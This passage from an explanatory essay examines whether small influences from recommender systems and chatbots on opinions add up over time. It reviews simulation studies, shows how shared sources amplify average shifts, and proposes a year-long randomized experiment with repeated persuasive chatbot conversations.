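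There is also evidence that people tire of things. In another experiment, people's enjoyment of a song fell by 15 points out of 100 between ten seconds and one minute into it. Both effects occur in the laboratory but work in opposite directions, and these short experiments don't show which would be stronger after a year of recommendations. Curmei and colleagues say they didn't test their rules on data from any recommender and don't claim the rules would fit.

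Research in another field also supports the idea that people are pulled back to their original opinions. *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System* (2025) uses a rule from the sociologist Noah Friedkin and the mathematician Eugene Johnsen, in which people average the opinions around them but stay attached to their starting view. It cites extensive studies of people that support the rule. If that attachment also holds against recommendations, shifts should level off instead of growing without limit, as in the last column of the table of jazz tracks.

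Barlacchi and colleagues simulated two further years of choices for 1,021 Amazon customers and 366 users of the music service Last.fm, starting from their real histories. The range of each person's choices narrowed over time at every tested rate of following recommendations, including zero. The narrowing must therefore come at least partly from the rule for independent choices, which drew 40% of the options from what the person had chosen before and another 40% from what was popular. Starting from real data makes a simulation more realistic, but the rule that generates the later choices is still an assumption.

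Some researchers now simulate users with language models instead of a formula. In *SimUSER* (2025), 50 film viewers, each played by a language model, browsed a service that recommended only action and horror films. They rated 500 randomly selected films after 5, 20 and 50 pages of recommendations, and came to rate action and horror higher than other genres, especially after 20 pages.

The paper treats this as evidence that the simulation can reproduce the exposure effect, and calls for further tests on other data. A simpler explanation may be that a language model given a long record of someone browsing action films infers that it is playing an action fan, and rates films accordingly. Its training data probably also included descriptions of the exposure effect. Researchers could check this by giving real people the same 50 pages and comparing the size of the change as well as its direction.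 They could also test the simulated viewers on an effect that had not been published when the model was trained.

### Many people, one model

Even a shift that doesn't grow over time can matter if it moves many people the same way. Suppose a country gets its political information from 1,000 equally popular sources, and each moves its audience by about 3 points in a direction unrelated to the others. The shifts mostly cancel out, and the average opinion typically moves by 3 ÷ √1000, or less than 0.1 points. With ten sources it moves by about 1 point, and with a single chatbot that everybody uses, by the full 3, even though each person is influenced equally in all three cases.

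Having ten chatbots instead of one might do little to cancel out their individual leans. Companies train them on much of the same text and adjust them in similar ways, so they may all lean in the same direction.

Conversely, recommendations can influence every individual without changing the overall distribution of opinions, according to work by Lanzetti and colleagues that Mollabagher and Naghizadeh cite. For example, if as many people move from left to right as from right to left, national polls won't change.

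Recommendations can also make people's choices more alike. In simulations by Barlacchi and colleagues, three of the eight recommenders more than doubled the overlap between Amazon customers' purchases when people always followed the recommendations, compared with when they never did. On Last.fm, the overlap rose by at most 15%, perhaps because there was far more to choose from.

People also influence one another, which makes the total effect harder to measure. Suppose the 40% weight on a user's latest opinion in the example above went to her friends' average opinion instead. If everyone starts at 0 and always clicks on items at 10, everyone settles at 3.3. Suppose an experimenter then takes one woman off the recommendations. Her opinion becomes half her original view and half her friends' average, so she settles at 1.7 rather than 0 because her friends still get recommendations. Comparing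 her with her friends would give an effect of 1.7 points, half the total effect of 3.3.

### A study that could show accumulation

An experiment to test whether small effects add up would have to vary how many times people are exposed to the same influence. Researchers could randomly assign people to talk to a chatbot that argues for a policy, either once, or monthly or weekly for a year, or to have neutral conversations on the same schedule. Another group could hear both sides in turn. A separate organisation could run the surveys under another name a week after the last conversation, as Walter did.

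The weekly group would be the most informative. In the table of conversations above, its predicted effect a week after the last conversation is about 10 points if effects add steadily and about 5 points if their total has a ceiling of 10 points. If answers have a standard deviation of 30 points, about 500 people in the weekly group and 500 in its control group would be enough to tell these predictions apart. With monthly conversations, the predictions differ by less than half a point, and telling them apart would take nearly 70,000 people per group.

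The surveys should continue after the conversations stop. The weekly group's shift would fall to about half a point within three months if effects fade steadily, but much of it would remain if part of each shift is permanent.

Dropout would be a serious problem over a year. Researchers could reduce the resulting bias by paying people for completing surveys whether or not they have kept up the conversations, and by reporting the intention-to-treat effect. Because repeated questions can distort people's answers, a randomly chosen part of each group should answer the survey only at the end.

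To capture the influence of friends, researchers would have to assign whole towns or schools to a condition instead of individuals. People in one town resemble one another, so such a study needs many towns, and adding more people in each town helps much less. If 50 towns had the persuasive chatbot and 50 had the neutral one, researchers could also randomly choose some people in the first 50 to have no chatbot. Comparing those people with residents of the neutral towns would show how much of the effect reaches people who never use the system.
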